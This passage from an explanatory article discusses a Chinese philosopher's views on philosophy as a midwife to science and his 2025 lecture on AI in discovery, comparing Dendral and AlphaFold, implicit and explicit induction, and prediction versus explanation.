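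Zhang, Jiang and Liu (2021) made the boldest claims later in the year, in *哲学建设* ("Building up philosophy"). Two of them were officials in the Academy's planning bureau, and the other was from a water ministry centre. They suggested that a "poverty of philosophy" may be the root cause of China's shortage of original research and great scientists. Citing Mencius's image of a seven-year illness that needs mugwort stored for three years, they asked the government to make the cultivation of philosophy a national strategy. Such a broad claim would need evidence that philosophy matters more than funding, incentives or academic freedom. Zhu's thesis is easier to defend because he claims only that philosophy can help.

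### Does philosophy really help scientists?

The biologist Jerry Coyne asked for examples of academic philosophy, as opposed to "people thinking", helping science in *How does philosophy help science?* (2014), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He accepted that philosophers can expose bad arguments, and cited Philip Kitcher's critique of sociobiology and Robert Pennock's of intelligent design. But exposing bad arguments is different from helping to develop a new theory.

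Coyne's distinction seriously weakens the case of Einstein. He was a physicist who thought hard about his concepts, and no university or academy had set out to make him a philosopher. In *Einstein's unique scientific methods and philosophical ideas have great power*, Li (2025) argues that Einstein created his own theory of knowledge while inventing relativity. If so, some of his philosophy grew out of the physics, and teaching philosophy first might not produce the same result. Looking only at philosophical geniuses also leaves out physicists such as Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg, who won Nobel Prizes for highly original work and whom Hao names among the scientists who were indifferent or hostile to philosophy.

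What "philosopher-scientist" means also matters. Li (2024), in *哲人科学家* ("Philosopher-scientists"), defines one as a great scientist and a great philosopher in the same person, and urges China to train its own. Such people are so rare that no training programme could count on producing one. *新时代科技强国语境下科学原创精神的哲学意蕴及培育*, an article on how to cultivate scientific originality, describes a more modest ideal, a researcher who combines a philosopher's reasoning with a scientist's ability to do empirical work. Universities could plausibly train many such researchers, but Einstein's achievements are poor evidence of what those researchers would achieve.

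Better evidence for Zhu's thesis comes from smaller, more recent cases. In 2019 the philosopher Lucie Laplane and colleagues, mostly scientists, described her work on what makes a cell a stem cell. Some tumours contain stem cells that keep the cancer growing. If being a stem cell is a fixed property of those cells, killing them all should stop the tumour, but if it depends on a cell's surroundings, other cells can take their place and a treatment has to change the surroundings as well. Conceptual work by a professional philosopher thus has consequences for the laboratory. Bai cites the paper. Coyne discussed it on Why Evolution Is True, in *Why science needs philosophy* (2020), agreeing that philosophy can aid thinking about science but denying that it can discover truths about the world. Zhu's thesis is compatible with that denial, because it treats philosophy as a midwife, a role that does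 not require philosophy to make discoveries itself.

In *How Philosophy of Science Can Enhance Research in Science and Engineering*, Plaisance and Doody (2026) found that scientists and engineers who had worked with philosophers of science reported clearer concepts, improved methods and lasting changes in how they approach research. The lasting changes are close to what Zhu hopes for. But these findings rely on participants' own judgments of the benefit, and better research habits are still far from the original breakthroughs that Zhu says China needs.

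### Analytic philosophy in Chinese

Some Chinese philosophers have found a similar lack of originality in their own field. Chen (2018) complained in *哲学研究的两条路径* ("Two paths of philosophical research") that scholars in China overwhelmingly interpret classic texts, and that almost nobody develops new theories about philosophical problems or current affairs. In October 2019 Zhu published an essay in *Chinese Social Sciences Today* on how analytic philosophy, a problem-centred tradition, could become Chinese.

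Making philosophy Chinese could mean writing it in Chinese or drawing on Chinese thought, and each has its own difficulty. Huang (2022) addresses writing in Chinese in *The dilemma of analytic philosophy in Chinese*, arguing that an original or critical article contributes to knowledge but does not serve its audience, whereas a survey article serves the audience but adds nothing to knowledge. Zhu's publications partly fit this pattern, since his detailed arguments about volition are in English and most of his known Chinese pieces are for general readers, although the specialist paper on evidence is an exception.

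Drawing on Chinese thought has a longer history. Bertrand Russell, one of the founders of analytic philosophy, lectured in China in 1920 and 1921. Xu (2022), in *被尘封的汉语分析哲学原创史* ("The forgotten history of original analytic philosophy in Chinese"), argues that the Chinese philosophers who studied Russell most closely did much more than repeat him. Jin Yuelin built a metaphysics around the Dao that owed little to British empiricism, and Feng Youlan defended metaphysics against the Vienna Circle philosophers, who dismissed it as meaningless. Feng and Zhang Dainian also rejected Russell's view that the theory of knowledge starts from the private experience of a single mind, and favoured a more realist one.

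## Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery

In his article on philosophy as midwife, Zhu considered how philosophers could help scientists make original discoveries. Almost five years later, on November 27, 2025, he gave a lecture on machines that help make such discoveries, "From Dendral to AlphaFold", at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. This account of his arguments relies on a short summary that the host institute, AI-HSS (2025), published four days later. Zhu did not write the summary, so some of the wording may be the institute's, and it omits most of the steps in his arguments.

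### Zhu's route to AI

Zhu's first degree was in computer science, but his early philosophical papers are about people rather than machines. In 2017, Southeast University mentioned that he had later been a visiting scholar at the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience in London and had translated a book called *Mind* into Chinese. This was probably Thagard's textbook, which compares theories of thinking as rule-following with theories based on networks of simple connected units. Dendral belongs to the first tradition and AlphaFold to the second. Zhu may therefore have taken the comparison in his lecture from the book, but this is only an inference from his career.

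Southeast University also expected his 2017 lecture on AI to combine traditional philosophy with cognitive science. The university's notice for the lecture did not list the "four basic issues" mentioned in its title.

### From written rules to learned patterns

Researchers at Stanford University began work on Dendral in 1965. AI-HSS described it as the first expert system of practical value. An expert system combines facts and rules taken from human specialists with a program that draws conclusions from them.

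Dendral's task was to work out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and mass spectrum. Chemists obtain a mass spectrum by breaking molecules into charged fragments and measuring the fragments' masses. Suppose an unknown compound has the formula C₅H₁₀O, which gives each molecule a mass of 86, and its spectrum has a strong peak at 57. The compound might be a ketone, a molecule with a carbon–oxygen group between two other carbon atoms. Ketones tend to break on one side of this group or the other, and the group, which has a mass of 28, stays with the detected fragment. Both possible fragments include the group, so their masses add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. One of Dendral's rules, in simplified form, was to look for such pairs. Here 57 + 57 = 86 + 28, so the compound is probably a ketone with two equal sides.

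The program then listed the structures that fitted the formula and the clues, predicted a spectrum for each, and ranked them by how well the prediction matched the real spectrum. Three ketones have the formula C₅H₁₀O. Two should produce peaks at 43 and 71, and only 3-pentanone should produce one at 57.

A chemist could read and dispute every rule behind this answer. But specialists had to write the rules, and Ji Rongrong, a computer scientist at Xiamen University, points out that nobody can list them all. In Ji's example, a program that has the facts that artemisinin acts against *Plasmodium* and that malaria is a disease cannot answer the question "What is *Plasmodium*?"

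AlphaFold, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. According to ShanghaiTech University, a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many for a program to test one by one.

DeepMind instead trained a neural network on structures that biologists had already determined by experiment. The training software compared each predicted shape with the known one and adjusted the network's parameters, tens of millions of numbers, to reduce the error. Given a new protein, AlphaFold searches databases for similar chains in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one must compensate for a change at the other. The network uses these clues and the patterns it learned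 in training to predict the position of each atom, and it also estimates the prediction's accuracy. Chemists did not give the network a rule for folding, and nobody can find one by reading its parameters.

According to AI-HSS, Zhu used AlphaFold to show how much more efficient discovery has become. Figures in Leslie's *Artificial Intelligence Could Revolutionize Science* (2024) support him. Researchers spent about 50 years and $2 billion determining some 200,000 protein structures by experiment, whereas AlphaFold had predicted more than 220 million by mid-2022. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits the system's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, with solving a fifty-year-old problem. However, the 220 million structures are predictions, and AlphaFold could not have learned to make them without the experimental ones.

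### A fifth paradigm

Zhu told the audience that academics are coming to recognise AI for Science, the use of AI to make or speed up discoveries, as a "fifth research paradigm". The first four, which the computer scientist Jim Gray set out in a 2007 talk, are the empirical, theoretical, computational and data-intensive paradigms. Astronomy has examples of all four. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Isaac Newton explained their motions with general laws, later astronomers simulated orbits on computers, and astronomers now search huge sky surveys for unnoticed objects.

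Zhu is right that the label "fifth paradigm" has spread. Chris Bishop of Microsoft used it in 2022, and *The fifth era of science*, an essay in *PLOS Biology*, has a similar label in its title. It is less clear that AI for Science differs enough from data-intensive research to count as a separate paradigm.

Fudan University's *科学智能白皮书 2025* (2025), a white paper on AI for science, gives a reason to separate data-intensive methods from newer ones. Data-intensive methods find statistical associations but not causes, and they work badly with poor data and complex systems. Newer methods build existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, into the network. AlphaFold is partly of the newer kind because its designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distances between any three amino acids must form a possible triangle. But it also depends on decades of collected data, as data-intensive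 research does.

Phetmanee's *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a more gradual change. Over sixty years, scientists have handed one bottleneck after another to machines, from inference to search, measurement and finally the whole workflow, and have uncovered a harder problem each time. Zhu starts with Dendral, which fits this history better than it fits the numbering that puts AI for Science fifth. Dendral, an expert system, is older than data-intensive science, so AI for Science comes fifth only if the term excludes expert systems.

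The word "paradigm" is also too strong. Kuhn used it for a framework that scientists abandon for a better one. Biologists have not abandoned experiments, which they use to check AlphaFold's predictions. Zhu's claim is more plausible if "paradigm" just means a way of doing research that can exist alongside others.

### Implicit and explicit induction

Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion. Zhu contrasted the "implicit induction" of machine learning with traditional induction, in which scientists state the conclusion in concepts. Johannes Kepler's work on the planets shows the difference, though AI-HSS does not give Zhu's example.

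| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Length of year (Earth = 1) | Distance cubed | Year squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 141 | 141 |

Kepler noticed that the last two columns agree and stated a law: the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its average distance. Anyone can apply the law to Saturn, whose distance is 9.54, and correctly get a year of 29.5 Earth years.

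A neural network can learn from the same four planets without any formula. It starts with random parameters, predicts the length of each year from the distance, and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever it is wrong. It eventually fits all four planets, but what it has learned exists only as a list of numbers. It may also do badly on Saturn, because many networks continue in roughly a straight line beyond their training data, and a straight line through Mars and Jupiter gives Saturn a year of only 23.6 Earth years. With thousands of planets at all distances, the network would be far more accurate, but its parameters would still not be a statement of Kepler's law.

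Zhu's contrast holds for networks like AlphaFold but not for machine learning in general. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits the data. Ma Yanqing of Peking University, in a lecture on AI in physics, presents this method as an automated version of what Kepler did by hand. Ma's own system, AI-Newton, goes further. In May 2025, Ma reported that, given noisy data from problems in mechanics and no prior knowledge of physics, it defined its own concepts and used them to recover Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. These are explicit inductions by a machine, though physicists already knew the results.

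Implicit induction can also be a step towards explicit induction. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on thirty years of data about the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then applied symbolic regression to what the network had learned and recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

*A Preliminary Study of Machine Learning and Logic of Scientific Discovery* supports a cautious view of such successes. According to the paper, recent programs can find scientific concepts, and even simple theories, without the prior knowledge that earlier rule-based programs needed. The remaining difficulties include where the training data come from, how to choose observations and experiments, and how to model causes. The first two are not apparent in Kepler's table, because astronomers had already decided that distance and period were worth measuring.

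### Prediction and explanation

Zhu also argued that "learning-based explanation" is supplementing, or even challenging, classical models of scientific explanation. The best known of these is the deductive model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from true premises that include at least one general law and, usually, some particular facts. Saturn's year is an example:

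- Law: the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its distance.
- Fact: Saturn's distance is 9.54.
- Conclusion: Saturn's year is 29.5 Earth years.

AlphaFold's output does not have this form. Someone could deduce a protein's predicted shape from its amino acids and the network's parameters, but the parameters are not laws of nature. The prediction gives a biologist good reason to believe that the protein has a certain shape, but does not show why it has that shape or how the chain folds into it. Critics of the deductive model used a flagpole to make a similar distinction. A person can deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

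Experiments with mutations show that the difference matters in practice. If biologists understood why a protein folds as it does, they could say how changing one amino acid would affect it. In 2022 Buel and Walters tested AlphaFold on proteins with mutations known to disrupt their structure, and it predicted nearly normal shapes. It had learned what natural proteins look like, which is not enough to answer every question about altered ones. ShanghaiTech University argues more generally in its July 2026 review of AI for science that researchers cannot rely on correlation alone and need to build physical laws and causal reasoning into their systems.

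Dendral was closer to the classical model. Its makers called it "a program for generating explanatory hypotheses" in the title of a 1968 paper, which *Survey on recent progress of AI for chemistry* cites. The structure of 3-pentanone and the rule about how ketones break together explain the peak at 57. By this measure, scientists gained much predictive power between Dendral and AlphaFold but lost some explanation.

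The claim that learned models supplement classical explanation is easier to defend. A biologist who wants to know why a drug works on one protein but not another might use AlphaFold and find that only one has a pocket of the right shape. The biologist can then use that predicted shape in an ordinary chemical explanation of the difference. "Learning-based explanation" might also mean explaining a network's behaviour by its training data and the error it was trained to reduce, but that would explain the network rather than the protein.

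To really challenge the classical model, Zhu would need a position like Huiren Bai's in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning* (2022). Bai argues that machines produce knowledge that humans can barely comprehend, and that demands to make it interpretable may be misplaced. This could be right about knowledge without being right about explanation. People often know that something is true, for example that a medicine works, long before anyone can explain why.

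In *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, Song attributes AlphaFold's reliability to the ways its predictions connect with other scientific products and with the scientific community, not to their matching the proteins themselves. This describes well how biologists come to trust a prediction, since they compare it with experiments and use it in further work. But some of that work would fail if the predicted shape were wrong, so a match with the protein still matters.

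AI systems sometimes state their reasons. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof, people can read each step and a computer can check it. Zhu's distinction is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for separating human science from machine science.

### Tool or "collaborator"

According to AI-HSS, Zhu also explored how AI might restructure the scientific community, either as a tool or as a "collaborator". The summary does not record which description he preferred.

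AlphaFold is a tool. A biologist chooses a protein, and the program returns its shape. Some newer systems are better described as collaborators. Fudan University credits recent AI with proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, and Phetmanee traces the history up to autonomous agents that carry out the full research workflow. ShanghaiTech University expects AI to work with human scientists rather than replace them, with the humans planning the research, criticising causal claims and overseeing its ethics.

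One objection to calling an AI system a collaborator is that collaborators share responsibility. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* ruled that a language model could not be an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a program cannot be. This objection applies however capable the system is, since it could contribute the main idea of a paper and still be unable to answer for a mistake in it.

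AI could change the scientific community even if it remains a tool. Most university laboratories cannot afford the computing power needed to train the largest models, so companies may come to decide which scientific problems the best systems are used on.

### Risk, ethics and consciousness

Zhu's one reported statement on the risks of AI came in answer to a question from Yuan Qin, a professor in the audience, who asked how to understand the similarity between the way AI models, such as neural networks for vision, and the brain process information. In a 2014 study of this similarity, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could also be used to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to images.

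According to the summary, Zhu replied that AI developers should combine the advantages of silicon-based computing with lessons from carbon-based intelligence, the intelligence of living things. He said they should take the benefits of the technology while setting up ethical safeguards, so that it does not get out of control and erode social structures and "human subjectivity". The phrase probably translates *zhutixing* (主体性), which refers to people's standing as subjects who think and act for themselves, not to their private feelings.

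The answer is very general, and few people working on AI would disagree with it. Zhu named no particular system or safeguard, and did not say who should set up the safeguards or how likely a loss of control is. The summary ends by mentioning a "governance framework" for the fifth paradigm, but this is the institute's comment on the event, not a proposal by Zhu.

Judging by their titles, none of the five works in Xiamen University's database is about AI. Chinese-language searches found no text by Zhu on machine consciousness, and it remains unclear whether he has written about machine ethics, language models or AI governance. His 2006 defence of functionalism does not establish his view on machine consciousness, because a functionalist can still doubt that any computer performs the functions that consciousness requires.
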